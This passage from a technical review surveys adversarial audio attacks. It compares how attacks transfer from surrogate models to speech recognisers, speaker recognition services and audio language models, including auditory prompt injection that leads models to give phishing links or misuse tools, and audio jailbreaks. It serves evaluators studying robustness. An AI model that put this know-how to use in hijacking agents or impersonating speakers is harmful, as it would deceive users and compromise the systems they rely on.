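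The targets' average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. The least affected target, a Whisper model fine-tuned on Polish, reached 68.4%, and the worst affected, another fine-tuned on Arabic, reached 110.0%. The character error rate, which is based on wrong letters instead of wrong words, rose from 4.3% to 48.3%.

More fine-tuning did little to protect the models. In a separate experiment, Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned two of them on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech. The error rate on clean audio kept falling with more data, but between 30 and 1,000 hours the WER under attack fell by only 4 to 5 percentage points, to about 82%. An organisation could therefore fine-tune a public model on a large amount of its own data, and the original could still be an excellent surrogate for attacking it.

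They describe this transfer as close to white-box strength. That is plausible but hard to verify from their figures, because they treat the transferred result as a lower bound for the undefended targets. The same altered audio raised the public models' WER to about 136% on average, so some of the effect is lost when the attack transfers to their descendants.

### Surrogates closer to a defended target

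Nafez and colleagues also ran something close to the experiment described earlier, keeping the attack fixed and bringing the surrogate closer to the target in steps. Their targets were trained with their own defence, TransferBreaker, which continues training a model on attacked audio so that it learns to transcribe that audio correctly. The numbers are therefore much lower than the 92.6% for undefended models and are not comparable with it. The table gives WER, with the clean error rate added as a baseline.

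| What the attacker has | Surrogate | Polish, Whisper | Polish, wav2vec 2.0 | Portuguese, Whisper | Portuguese, wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 12.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% | 23.9% |
| The public base model | The base model, untuned | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% |
| The defence procedure as well | Base model trained with the defence on other speech data | 44.1% | 40.7% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
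| The target's training data as well | The same, trained on the target's data with a different seed | 48.6% | 45.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| The target's weights | The target itself (white-box) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 58.3% | 61.0% |

Averaged over the four columns, the white-box attack added about 41 percentage points to the clean error rate, and the untuned surrogate added 9. Training the surrogate with the target's defence procedure but different data brought the increase to about 28 points, and using the target's own data brought it to 32. Most of the gain from training the surrogate therefore came from knowing how the target had been trained. Access to the target's private recordings added much less, even though the substitute data was clean audiobook speech and the target's data came from volunteers with ordinary microphones.

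The surrogate that differed only in its seed produced more than three-quarters of the white-box increase, whereas a DeepSpeech2 pair that differed only in seed showed no targeted transfer. The two experiments differ in several ways. For example, these models start from the same pretrained weights, and the attack only has to cause errors. Still, the result shows that random differences in training do not always protect modern recognisers. They did weaken the attack, which remained 8 to 9 points short of white-box access in all four columns.

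Changing the surrogate can also reverse the ranking of defences. Nafez and colleagues compared three ways of training on attacked audio. Standard adversarial fine-tuning generates the training attacks against the model as it trains. Base-AFT generates them against the fixed public base model, and TransferBreaker combines attacks from both. The figures below are averages over six Polish and Portuguese targets.

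| Defence | WER, attack from the public base model | WER, attack from a defence-aware surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 38% | 45% |
| Base-AFT | 23% | 57% |
| TransferBreaker | 24% | 43% |

Base-AFT looks like the best of the three defences when the attack uses the untuned surrogate, and standard fine-tuning looks by far the worst, but Base-AFT is the worst when the surrogate is trained. Base-AFT had prepared its target models for exactly the attack in the first column, so that column mostly shows that the preparation worked. Someone who chose a defence using only the downloaded, untuned surrogate would have chosen badly. The results have no error bars, so the difference between 23% and 24% means little, but gaps of 12 points or more are unlikely to be due to chance.

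### Two surrogates at the same budget

Nafez and colleagues always used a surrogate from the target's own family. *Hearing the Unspoken* compares surrogates across families, at a fixed SNR of 20 dB. In its attack, which is meant for live speech, a generator network takes the first one to four seconds of a recording and a language model's prediction of the upcoming words, and produces a perturbation for a later three-second stretch. The experimenters trained one set of generators against wav2vec 2.0 Large and another against HuBERT Large, then tested each set on both models. WER on clean audio was about 2% throughout. The following results are for perturbations that start as soon as the input audio ends.

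| Listening time | wav2vec 2.0 surrogate, on itself | wav2vec 2.0 surrogate, on HuBERT | HuBERT surrogate, on itself | HuBERT surrogate, on wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 35.6% | 19.1% | 21.2% | 12.0% |
| 2 seconds | 32.7% | 19.0% | 25.2% | 3.9% |
| 3 seconds | 22.7% | 11.6% | 14.6% | 7.4% |
| 4 seconds | 20.6% | 9.1% | 15.0% | 6.7% |

These error rates cover the whole recording, although the attack applies to only three seconds of it. Within those three seconds, the strongest transfer from wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT produced a median WER of 55.6%.

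Across all twelve combinations of listening time and delay, attacks from the wav2vec 2.0 surrogate averaged 11.3% on HuBERT, and attacks from HuBERT averaged 8.4% on wav2vec 2.0. The researchers concluded that wav2vec 2.0 is the more dangerous surrogate. They suggested that its training objective produces features that are easier to separate and therefore more widely shared, but acknowledged that they had no definitive test of this.

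The wav2vec 2.0 surrogate did better on average, but in only eight of the twelve combinations. With two seconds of listening, the HuBERT surrogate scored 3.9% without a delay and 12.0% with a one-second delay, although a delay should make the attack harder. Because neighbouring runs can differ this much, the three-point difference in averages is weak evidence of a real difference between the two models.

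A better reason for doubt is that Olivier and colleagues had tested the same two models and found the opposite. Attacks crafted on HuBERT scored 71.8% on wav2vec 2.0, while attacks crafted on wav2vec 2.0 scored 49.3% on HuBERT. They optimised a targeted attack separately for each recording, whereas the generators in *Hearing the Unspoken* make an untargeted perturbation in one pass, without access to the speech it will cover. The better surrogate seems to depend on the attack, so an evaluator can't simply pick the one that did best in an earlier study that used a different attack.

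The same generators had almost no effect on Whisper-small. Its clean WER was about 4%, and four versions of the attack, using either surrogate, raised it by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points on average. The researchers attributed this to Whisper's architecture, which can use the surrounding context to repair a damaged stretch of audio.

Whisper resisted attacks made on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, but this doesn't show that it resists transfer attacks in general. The fine-tuned Whisper models that Nafez and colleagues attacked reached error rates of 68% to 110% when the surrogate was also a Whisper model, even at a stricter budget. Architecture can't fully explain Whisper's resistance, because Speech2Text is also an encoder–decoder model, and audio crafted on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT raised its error rate from 3.5% to 63%. Speech2Text was one of the four targets without self-supervised pretraining in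 the 2022 experiment. Whisper's much larger training set may account for the difference, and so may the weaker, three-second attack. Using the same method to attack Whisper-small from a Whisper surrogate and from a wav2vec 2.0 surrogate would separate the explanations, but none of these studies did so.

### Why a related surrogate works better

Most of these results fit a simple account based on gradients. Write $g_s$ for the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the audio and $g_t$ for the target's. A one-step attack moves every sample by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of $g_s$. For a small change, the target's loss then rises by approximately

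$$\epsilon \sum_i g_{t,i} \, \mathrm{sign}(g_{s,i}).$$

A sample contributes to the attack if the surrogate's and target's gradients have the same sign there, and works against it if they differ. Suppose that all $n$ entries of the target's gradient have the same magnitude $m$ and that the signs agree on a share $a$ of them. The target's loss then rises by $\epsilon m n (2a - 1)$. Full agreement gives the white-box result, $\epsilon m n$, while agreement on half the samples, as expected by chance, gives no rise. Agreement on 55% gives a tenth of the white-box rise. The attack can therefore have some effect even if the surrogate matches the target's signs only slightly more often than chance, because the small advantage adds up over all the samples in the recording.

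Nafez and colleagues use the same approximation to analyse their defence, which reduces the target's response along the base model's gradient. The approximation also explains why fine-tuned descendants are so vulnerable. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and changes them in small steps, so the two models' gradients are identical at first, and the experiment with 1,000 hours of speech suggests that they still largely agree afterwards.

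Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were trained separately, so shared weights can't explain why attacks transfer between them. Olivier and colleagues propose that such pairs of models have learned the same features. Speech is highly redundant, so transcribing it requires only some of the information in the signal, and two recognisers trained only to transcribe may rely on different parts. Self-supervised pretraining requires a model to predict the signal itself, which pushes it to learn nearly all of that information, so what two pretrained models learn overlaps more. This is a hypothesis, and Olivier and colleagues did not measure the overlap directly.

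They did test one consequence, that an attack which has to control more of the output should depend on more features and so need more overlap. They trained five small recognisers without self-supervised pretraining and crafted attacks that only had to add the word "But" to the start of the transcript. These attacks transferred 18% of the time on average, compared with 0% in earlier tests with full target sentences. A parallel experiment on image classifiers gave a similar result. Attacks that forced only the top prediction transferred more than 30% of the time. When attacks had to force several top predictions in a chosen order, transfer fell towards the 10% expected from chance, while white-box success stayed above 95%.

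Overfitting can also reduce transfer, because an attack that runs for many steps can start to exploit quirks of the surrogate that no other model shares. Chen and colleagues suspected overfitting in the DeepSpeech experiments and thought it mattered more than differences between the models. It appeared on a small scale in the digit study by Abdullah and colleagues, where transfer for the version without hand-designed features fell from 65% after 50 steps to 57% after 500.

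Olivier and colleagues found a much larger effect. They normally ran the attack with the surrogate's dropout on, which disabled random parts of the network at each step so that the attack could not rely on any one of them. With dropout off, the attack succeeded faster on the surrogate but did not transfer at all. A high success rate on the surrogate therefore does not guarantee a strong transfer attack.

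### What training the surrogate adds

The surrogate's own training affects transfer even when the target is unknown. Olivier and colleagues used three versions of one pretrained wav2vec 2.0 model as surrogates, fine-tuned on 960 hours, 10 hours and 1 hour of transcribed speech. Against a larger wav2vec 2.0 model with different pretrained weights, their character-level targeted success was 44.6%, 13.5% and 8.3% respectively. The last two rates are no better than an unrelated sentence would score. The 10-hour and 1-hour surrogates still reached 64.1% and 53.4% against the 960-hour version, which shared their pretrained weights.

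More pretraining data also helped. A wav2vec 2.0 surrogate pretrained on 60,000 hours beat one pretrained on 960 hours on four of five targets, by 10 to 20 percentage points. Larger models had no such clear advantage. HuBERT Large was a better surrogate than HuBERT XLarge, which is three times larger, against every other model tested. Earlier research on image classifiers, reviewed by Abdullah and colleagues, found that complex models make transfer harder and that a model's accuracy and the smoothness of its gradients also affect transfer. It is uncertain whether this explains the HuBERT result, because the attack was also less successful on HuBERT XLarge itself (87.7%) than on HuBERT Large (97%). The search may have needed more steps on the larger model.

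An evaluator who doesn't know which surrogate suits the target can use several at once. *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* (2023) applies this idea to speech recognisers. The usual method adds up the surrogates' losses, so that the search favours changes that mislead all of them over changes that exploit the peculiarities of one. The attack on twelve recognisers described above combined two surrogates in this way. It kept the version of the altered audio that worked best on a third model, which the search had not attacked. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025) also attributes poor transfer to crafting attacks against individual models, but directs the search at acoustic representations.

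The gain from an ensemble probably depends on how different its members are. When Nafez and colleagues attacked their defended Polish models through six surrogates at once, WER was only about 2 points higher than with a single surrogate, and the attack needed roughly twelve times the gradient computation. All six were snapshots from one surrogate's training run, with the same architecture, data and starting weights. They probably share most of their quirks, so this small gain is weak evidence of what six unrelated models would have achieved.

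## How the surrogate changes results for speaker recognition and audio language models

Most of the evidence on speech recognisers comes from selected pairs of models. For speaker recognition, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested every pairing of 14 models in *AS2T*. They crafted attacks on each model and tried them on the other 13, which gave 182 combinations of surrogate and target.

### Fourteen speaker recognition models against each other

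Each model turns a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the voice, and names the enrolled speaker whose embedding is most similar. The test had ten enrolled speakers with 100 recordings each. Every attack had the same perturbation budget, about 65 units on the 16-bit scale, compared with 45 in the earlier PGD example. For each pair, AS2T ran FGSM and then PGD with every number of steps from 2 to 30, and kept the most damaging of the 30 results. A poor result is therefore unlikely to come from a bad step count, but picking the best count requires queries to the target.

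The table shows results for one target, Xvector-P, which made no errors on the clean recordings. It is a time-delay neural network that takes MFCC features as input and was trained on the VoxCeleb1 and VoxCeleb2 speech datasets. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Surrogate | Architecture | Input | Training speech | Fall in accuracy, untargeted | Rise in targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
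| Xvector-C | Time-delay network | Filter banks | VoxCeleb1 | 58.6 | 17.8 |
| Ivector | Gaussian mixture | MFCC | VoxCeleb1 and 2 | 30.5 | 6.4 |
| ECAPA | Time-delay network | Filter banks | VoxCeleb1 | 14.3 | 4.5 |
| AutoSpeech (two models) | Convolutional | Spectrogram | VoxCeleb1 | 0.4 and 1.1 | 0.2 and 0.4 |
| SincNet | Convolutional | Raw waveform | TIMIT | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| AudioNet | Convolutional | Filter banks | LibriSpeech | 0.5 | 0.1 |
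| ResNet (four models) | Convolutional | Spectrogram | VoxCeleb1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.0 to 0.1 |
| GE2E | Recurrent | Filter banks | TIMIT | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| HuBERT | Transformer | Raw waveform | LibriLight | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Ten of the thirteen surrogates lowered the accuracy of the target, Xvector-P, by 1.1 points or less. An evaluator who picked one surrogate at random would probably have concluded that Xvector-P was almost immune, even though a white-box attack at the same budget reduced its accuracy to zero. The average fall across all thirteen was 8.3 points and the largest was 58.6. The variant sensitivity measure described earlier, applied to surrogates instead of settings, is 0.86.

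The best surrogate would have been hard to guess from a description of the models. Ivector shares the target's input features, training speech and scoring method, and differs only in architecture. Xvector-C has the target's architecture but different features and scoring, and did almost twice as much damage as Ivector. ECAPA is also a time-delay network and has the same input and training speech as Xvector-C, but did only a quarter as much damage. The AS2T team concluded that attacks generally transfer between models with the same architecture, but that a shared architecture is neither sufficient nor necessary for transfer, because training data and input type also matter.

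HuBERT's last place is surprising, since Olivier and colleagues had found a HuBERT model to be one of the best surrogates for attacking speech recognisers. In speaker recognition, attacks made with HuBERT lowered no other model's score by more than 9.7 points, but HuBERT's own score fell by 10 to 35 points under attacks made with every surrogate. HuBERT may be sensitive to any added noise of this size, which could be tested with a random-noise control.

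The target Xvector-C, by contrast, identified audio made with nine surrogates up to 3.2 points more accurately than the clean recordings.

Targeted attacks, which had to make the model name one randomly chosen speaker, transferred much less. The best of the 182 combinations, again Xvector-C against Xvector-P, raised the targeted success rate by 17.8 points, and only 26 combinations raised it by more than 6. If the errors behind the 58.6-point fall had been spread evenly over the nine wrong speakers, each would have received about 6.5% of the recordings, so the targeted attack did push the target model towards the chosen speaker, but weakly.

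### Why attacks transfer better in one direction

Transfer between two speaker models could depend heavily on which one was the surrogate. For example, GE2E lost 36.6 points to attacks crafted on SincNet, but SincNet lost only 4.3 points to attacks crafted on GE2E. Research on image classifiers often explains transfer by how similar two models' decision boundaries are. That explanation doesn't account for this difference, because similarity is the same in both directions and so predicts equal transfer.

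The AS2T team offered an explanation based on the target's gradient, which uses the same small-change approximation as the previous section. With $g_t$ again standing for the target's gradient, a change $\delta$ within the budget $\epsilon$ raises the target's loss by approximately

$$\sum_i \delta_i \, g_{t,i} \ \le\ \epsilon \sum_i |g_{t,i}| = \epsilon \, \|g_t\|_1.$$

The limit is therefore the budget times the L1 norm of the target's gradient (the sum of the absolute values of its entries). The surrogate affects how much of this limit an attack reaches, but not the limit itself.

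This can make transfer asymmetric even though the share $a$ of matching gradient signs is the same whichever model serves as the surrogate. In the simplified case from the previous section, the loss rose by $\epsilon m n (2a-1)$, where $mn$ is the L1 norm of the target's gradient. With $a = 0.6$, an attack in either direction achieves a fifth of the largest possible increase for its target, $\epsilon m n$. But if the L1 norm of B's gradient is ten times that of A's, the attack from A to B raises the loss ten times as much as the attack from B to A.

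The following table compares this account with some of the measured pairs. A model with a larger gradient should suffer more as the target.

| Models A and B | Gradient size of A | Gradient size of B | Fall in accuracy, A attacks B | Fall in accuracy, B attacks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SincNet and AudioNet | 0.007 | 0.156 | 20.8 | 8.1 |
| SincNet and GE2E | 0.007 | 0.026 | 36.6 | 4.3 |
| Xvector-C and ECAPA | 0.110 | 0.173 | 42.7 | 11.4 |
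| Xvector-P and HuBERT | 854,000,000 | 0.248 | 34.9 | 0.2 |

The first two rows are examples that AS2T gives, and the third also fits the explanation. The fourth contradicts it by a wide margin. Across all 91 pairs in the grid, the model with the larger gradient was more vulnerable in only 44, which is no better than chance. Two models, Xvector-P and Ivector, use a different scoring method and have gradients billions of times larger than the rest. Without them, the explanation holds for 38 of 66 pairs, which is still weak support.

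The inequality is sound, at least for small changes, but it is a poor predictor because the scale of a loss is arbitrary. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies the gradient by ten without changing any of the model's decisions. The bound also omits how much the loss must rise before the model identifies a different speaker, which affects accuracy. The argument explains why transfer need not be symmetric, but an evaluator can't use gradient sizes to choose a surrogate.

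Because of this asymmetry, the owner of a closed system can't identify dangerous surrogates by crafting attacks on that system and checking which public models they fool. This test would make HuBERT look like a serious threat to Xvector-P, although HuBERT is one of the least dangerous models in the grid.

### Surrogates built for the target speaker

All these speaker models were public, and the surrogates were used unmodified. In two 2023 studies, researchers tried to raise attack success against closed commercial systems without querying the target while crafting the audio.

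In *QFA2SR*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first tested ordinary transfer and found success rates below 6% on most targets, even when the surrogate had the same architecture, training data, input features and scoring method as the target. This agrees with the targeted results in the AS2T grid and suggests that sharing a design helps an attacker much less than sharing weights. Nafez and colleagues' attacks transferred very well to fine-tuned speech recognisers that had inherited weights from their surrogates.

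The QFA2SR team then made three changes:

- They replaced the standard loss functions from image research with losses suited to each speaker recognition task, because the standard ones produced audio that transferred less well.
- They attacked several different surrogates at once, with new rules for combining the scores.
- They distorted the audio inside the surrogate during the search, for example by adding reverberation or noise, changing the speed or dropping frequencies. An attack that survives these distortions is less likely to depend on the details of one model.

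None of these changes required training the surrogate to imitate the target. Together they raised targeted success by between 20.9% and 70.7% on four commercial services. Targeted success reached 89.6% on Microsoft Azure and 96% on the Chinese company Jingdong's service, where the attacker could submit up to four recordings. When the team played the audio to voice assistants through a loudspeaker, the attack succeeded 46% of the time on Apple's Siri, 60% on Google Assistant and 70% on Alibaba's TMall Genie.

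An evaluator who tested only ordinary transfer would have reported a very low attack success rate for systems that a better-prepared attacker could fool most of the time. The low rate here reflected the attack more than the target. However, the better-prepared attacker also knew more. The main experiments assumed that the attacker knew everyone enrolled in the target system and had voice samples from each of them.

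Duan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples*, reduced that requirement to a few seconds of speech from the person the attacker wants to impersonate. That is far too little to train a speaker recognition model, so they used voice conversion, which turns a recording of one person into the same sentence in another person's voice. They converted enough sentences from public datasets into the target speaker's voice to train the surrogate, and called the result "parrot speech". In their tests, a model trained on parrot speech performed similarly to one trained on the speaker's real recordings.

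Attacks crafted on these surrogates succeeded 45.8% to 80.8% of the time on open-source models, and 47.9% to 58.3% of the time when played aloud to an Apple HomePod, an Amazon Echo and a Google Home. The attacker knew nothing about the target model and tuned the surrogate only to the voice. Calling a surrogate "untuned" can therefore be misleading in speaker recognition, because a surrogate can match the target in the people it recognises, the model it uses, or both.

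In their own comparison, Duan and colleagues report a success rate 95.9% higher than QFA2SR's. Since their rates never exceeded 80.8%, QFA2SR must have averaged about 41% or less, which is below every figure its developers measured on voice assistants. The two teams tested different devices and gave the attacker different voice samples. Each team may also have tuned its own attack more carefully than its rival's, a common problem in comparisons of attacks. The two methods also add different kinds of sound to the recording. Duan and colleagues considered environmental sounds as well as noise and measured quality by listeners' ratings, so the comparison does not hold the size of the change fixed.

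### Audio language models and their open relatives

An attack on an audio language model usually tries to control what the model says or does. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can alter a recording, such as a song or a meeting, but cannot see or change what the user asks about it. Their attack, AudioHijack, tries to make the model do what the attacker wants, whatever the user asks. The attacker's goals ranged from making the model refuse to help to making it call tools without permission, for example to download a file.

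The AudioHijack team tested 13 open models with full access to the weights. Average success rates for each kind of misbehaviour ranged from 79% to 96% on user requests that were not used to craft the audio. SpeechGPT was much harder to attack, with success rates of 15% to 42%. The team attributed this to its small vocabulary of 1,000 audio tokens, which gives the search fewer ways to change what the model receives. Two other models that use tokens have vocabularies of more than 16,300.

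Full access alone did not guarantee a strong attack. On Mistral's open Voxtral-Mini model, audio crafted for one user request succeeded only 18% to 65% of the time on other requests. Adding a term to the loss raised these rates somewhat. Audio crafted on many requests had success rates above 77%.

The team then played audio from successful attacks to three commercial voice agents, one hosted by Microsoft Azure and two by Mistral. In the first two columns of results, the target was closely related to the open surrogate model. In the third, the surrogate was still Voxtral-Mini, but the target was the larger Voxtral-Small, which has the same audio encoder and a different language model.

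| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal, attacked from its open version | Voxtral-Mini, attacked from its open version | Voxtral-Small, attacked from open Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it can't hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Gives a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
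| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |
| Average | 75% | 72% | 45% |

Changing the language model while keeping the encoder reduced the attack's average success by more than a third. The drop was largest for the phishing link, where the output had to contain an exact address. Similarly, in speech recognition, attacks that had to control more of the output transferred less.

The success rates count only audio that had already worked on the surrogate, since the AudioHijack team picked 50 successful trials for each misbehaviour. This is reasonable for modelling an attacker, who can discard failures before using any audio, but it gives higher figures than counting every attempt would. For example, if 80% of attempts worked on the surrogate and 65% of those also worked on the target model, the success rate over all attempts could be as low as 52%.

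The size of AudioHijack's changes to the audio is also hard to compare with other studies. The attack disguises them as the natural echo of a room, and the team measured SNR against a version of the recording with echo already added. Its average SNR of 28.6 dB or more therefore doesn't mean its audio is closer to the original than the audio in the 27 dB attacks of Nafez and colleagues.

Microsoft told *IEEE Spectrum*, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos*, that the study tested the model through "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". The company added that in practice developers often build models into applications, and that it offers them tools and guidance for adding layers of protection.

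The statement fairly describes what the experiment measured, since the researchers sent audio straight to the model and defined the available tools themselves. They acknowledge that they did not test integrated platforms or devices. A confirmation step might stop some of the attacks. The open Voxtral-Mini often produced a confirmation request before sending an email, which helped limit the attack's success rate to 59% on a task that required reading the calendar and then emailing its contents. But the statement mentions only that developers can add protection, not how many have done so or how much the success rate would fall. A rate measured on the model is a reasonable estimate for an application that passes audio directly to the model, but a poor one for a protected product.

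### Shared audio encoders

Many audio language models consist of an audio encoder, which turns sound into a sequence of vectors, and a language model, which reads those vectors along with any written instructions. Training a good encoder is expensive, so developers often reuse a public one such as Whisper's. So the encoder may be public even when the language model and its safety training are secret.

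Write $E$ for the encoder, $D$ for everything after it and $p$ for the instructions, so that the model's answer is $D(E(x), p)$. Suppose an attacker finds a change $\delta$ that makes the encoder's output the same as for some other recording $z$, for example a spoken command. Then

$$E(x+\delta) = E(z) \quad \text{implies} \quad D(E(x+\delta), p) = D(E(z), p)$$

for every possible $D$. The system behaves exactly as if someone had played $z$, whatever language model it contains. In practice the match is only approximate, and a language model may magnify or ignore the remaining difference. Still, for an attack of this kind a public encoder is nearly a copy of the only part of the target that matters.

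Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, attacked Qwen2-Audio, an open model with a Whisper encoder. For each of three commands, they crafted a single perturbation using gradients from the encoder alone and added it to thousands of recordings by unseen speakers. Average success over the test datasets was between 72.8% and 92.6%, depending on the command. They counted an attack as successful only if the transcription matched the command exactly, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and spacing. A control with random noise of the same size ruled out the possibility that any disturbance would trigger the command.

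The attack could change each audio sample by up to 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, ten times the limit in the AS2T grid. All the experiments used the same audio language model, so they show that controlling the encoder is enough to control that model, but not how well the same audio would work on a second model with the same encoder.

The Voxtral-Small result is more direct evidence on that point, and its average of 45% is well below what a near-copy should give. One likely reason is that AudioHijack optimises the audio through the surrogate's language model as well as its encoder, so some of its effect probably depends on the language model, which the surrogate and Voxtral-Small do not share. An attack on the encoder alone might transfer better to Voxtral-Small. Developers may also train a borrowed encoder further, which would make the public encoder and the target related in the same way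 as the base and fine-tuned speech recognisers discussed earlier.

### Transfer between unrelated audio language models

The AudioHijack team considers transfer between model families insufficient, and most other tests support this view. Those tests mainly concern jailbreaks, which are attacks that try to make a model answer requests it should refuse.

*GRM* (2026) tested whether attacks transfer between four audio language models. A perturbation crafted on one model usually lost much of its effect on the other three. Qwen2.5-Omni was a partial exception as a surrogate, with success rates of 71.15% on LLaMA-Omni2 and 70.19% on MERaLiON. However, its perturbations were stronger and covered a wider range of frequencies, and WER rose to 43% and 29% on those two targets. The success rates may therefore be due to Qwen2.5-Omni being a better surrogate, or just to its attacks altering the audio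 more.

*AudioJailbreak* (2025) describes attacks on GPT-4o-Audio, a closed OpenAI model from 2024, using eight open surrogates. For a strong adversary, who controls the entire prompt, the success rate was 0% with every surrogate. For a weak adversary, it was between 13% and 34%, which seems odd because this adversary has less control over the prompt. *AudioJailbreak* attributes the 0% to safety training and filters that led the model to refuse harmful requests. If so, the model may have been responding to the content of the request, and the result is weak evidence about whether perturbations can transfer to it.

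The 0% also does not show that GPT-4o-Audio was safe from jailbreaks, because it is only a lower bound on the success rate that attackers could achieve. *JALMBench* (2025), a benchmark of jailbreak attacks, found that the model resisted most of them but failed against adversarially optimised audio.

The surrogate seems to matter much less when the attack works through the meaning of the words. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) examined jailbreaks written as text and converted to ordinary synthetic speech. Two such methods transferred between models with average success rates of 71% and 58%, and did consistently better than jailbreaks designed for audio alone. This is plausible because a perturbation has to exploit details of how a particular model processes sound, while any model that understands speech can understand a reworded request. These attacks are audible and have no perturbation budget,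 so their success rates are not comparable with those of hidden changes. But an evaluator who tests a closed audio language model only with perturbations from an unrelated surrogate could easily report a success rate near zero for a model that would comply with a spoken jailbreak.

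## How the loss function, steps and step size change results

An evaluator who has the target's weights needs no surrogate, but the measured success rate still depends on the attack's loss function, number of steps and step size. It can range from near 0% to 100% on the same model at the same perturbation budget. Much of the controlled evidence comes from speaker recognition models from 2022, with a few newer results from speech recognisers.

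### Losses that aim at the wrong outcome

In their AS2T study, Chen and colleagues also attacked one of their models, ECAPA, with full access to its weights. They set it up for open-set identification with ten enrolled speakers. Unlike in the transfer grid, the model rejects a voice as unknown if no similarity score reaches a threshold. The attacks started from recordings of enrolled speakers and had the same budget as in that grid, 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. An attack succeeded if the model named a different enrolled speaker. The table shows success rates for five losses.

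| What the search tries to achieve | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower probability for the true speaker (cross-entropy) | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Lower score for the true speaker | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Higher score for the best-placed rival | 37.6% | 81.4% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Rival's score above the true speaker's (margin loss) | 41.2% | 82.4% | 95.5% | 98.8% |
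| Rival's score above the true speaker's and the threshold | 41.6% | 84.6% | 98.7% | 100% |

After five steps, the cross-entropy attack made the model reject 99.9% of the recordings as unknown voices, but rejection did not count as success in this test.

The formula for the loss explains why. Write $S_i$ for the score of enrolled speaker $i$ and $\sigma_i = e^{S_i} / \sum_j e^{S_j}$ for the probability computed from it. To lower the log-probability of the true speaker $s$, the attacker can lower $S_s$ or raise a rival's score. The two derivatives are

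$$\frac{\partial \log \sigma_s}{\partial S_s} = 1 - \sigma_s, \qquad \frac{\partial \log \sigma_s}{\partial S_i} = -\sigma_i \quad (i \neq s).$$

If the nine rivals have equal scores, then $1 - \sigma_s = 9\sigma_i$, so lowering the true speaker's score slightly raises the loss nine times as much as raising one rival's score by the same amount. The search therefore mostly lowers the true speaker's score. Once that score is below the threshold (0.49 for ECAPA) and no rival's score is above it, the model rejects the voice. In closed-set identification, where the model must name someone, the attack with the same cross-entropy loss succeeded on every recording after five steps.

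No single loss was best for every task. In closed-set identification, the margin loss did better than cross-entropy on recordings of enrolled speakers, but worse on those of unenrolled speakers. In verification, the two losses AS2T tested gave identical results at every number of steps. Verification uses only one score, $S$, so each loss is a function $h(S)$ with gradient $h'(S)\,\nabla_x S$. If two such functions rise and fall together, their gradients have the same signs, and FGSM and PGD use only the signs.

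Whisper needed a change to the loss as well. Olivier and Raj found that the usual Carlini-Wagner attack had trouble forcing a chosen sentence, mainly because the first token was hard to change. They doubled its weight. For a target sentence of $L$ tokens with losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_L$, the new loss is

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\Big(2\ell_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{L} \ell_i\Big).$$

In a ten-token sentence, the modified loss raises the first token's share of the total weight from 10% to 18%. This probably helps because each of Whisper's tokens depends on the earlier ones, so a wrong first token can lead to more errors later. Olivier and Raj published targeted results only with the modified loss, so the size of the improvement is unknown. But an evaluator using the standard loss would have reported Whisper as harder to attack than it is.

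Another loss ignores the transcript and targets only language detection, which multilingual Whisper models perform before transcribing. With only 30 steps and a very quiet change to the audio (an SNR of 45 dB), this attack pushed the word error rate of a mid-sized Whisper model above 100% on Armenian and Lithuanian. It did less damage on Italian and English, which are much better represented in Whisper's training data. The best loss can therefore also depend on the language of the recordings.

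### How many steps are enough

The AS2T experiments also include targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model names a chosen speaker. The next table compares cross-entropy with the margin loss for these attacks on the same open-set task. The target is either a randomly chosen enrolled speaker or the enrolled speaker with the lowest score on the original recording.

| Steps | Random target, cross-entropy | Random target, margin | Least similar target, cross-entropy | Least similar target, margin |
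|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% | 9.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 2 | 65.7% | 49.6% | 46.6% | 21.5% |
| 3 | 92.1% | 75.5% | 85.8% | 53.8% |
| 4 | 99.1% | 90.7% | 97.1% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 96.0% | 99.4% | 92.0% |

With a random target and cross-entropy loss, attack success rose from 9.7% with one step to 99.8% with five. The step size also changed. The one-step attack, FGSM, used the whole perturbation budget at once, while each PGD step used a fifth of it.

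Extra steps also made up for a less efficient loss. For a random target, the gap between the two losses fell from 16 percentage points after two steps to less than 4 after five. Extra steps did not help the untargeted cross-entropy attack in the first table, because its search was moving toward a rejection.

Five steps were enough to change one decision about a speaker, but Olivier and Raj allowed up to 2,000 to make Whisper output a full sentence of their choice. They capped the size of the change to the audio, starting at an SNR of about 15 dB. After each success, up to eight times, they multiplied the cap by 0.7, which lowered it by about 3.1 dB.

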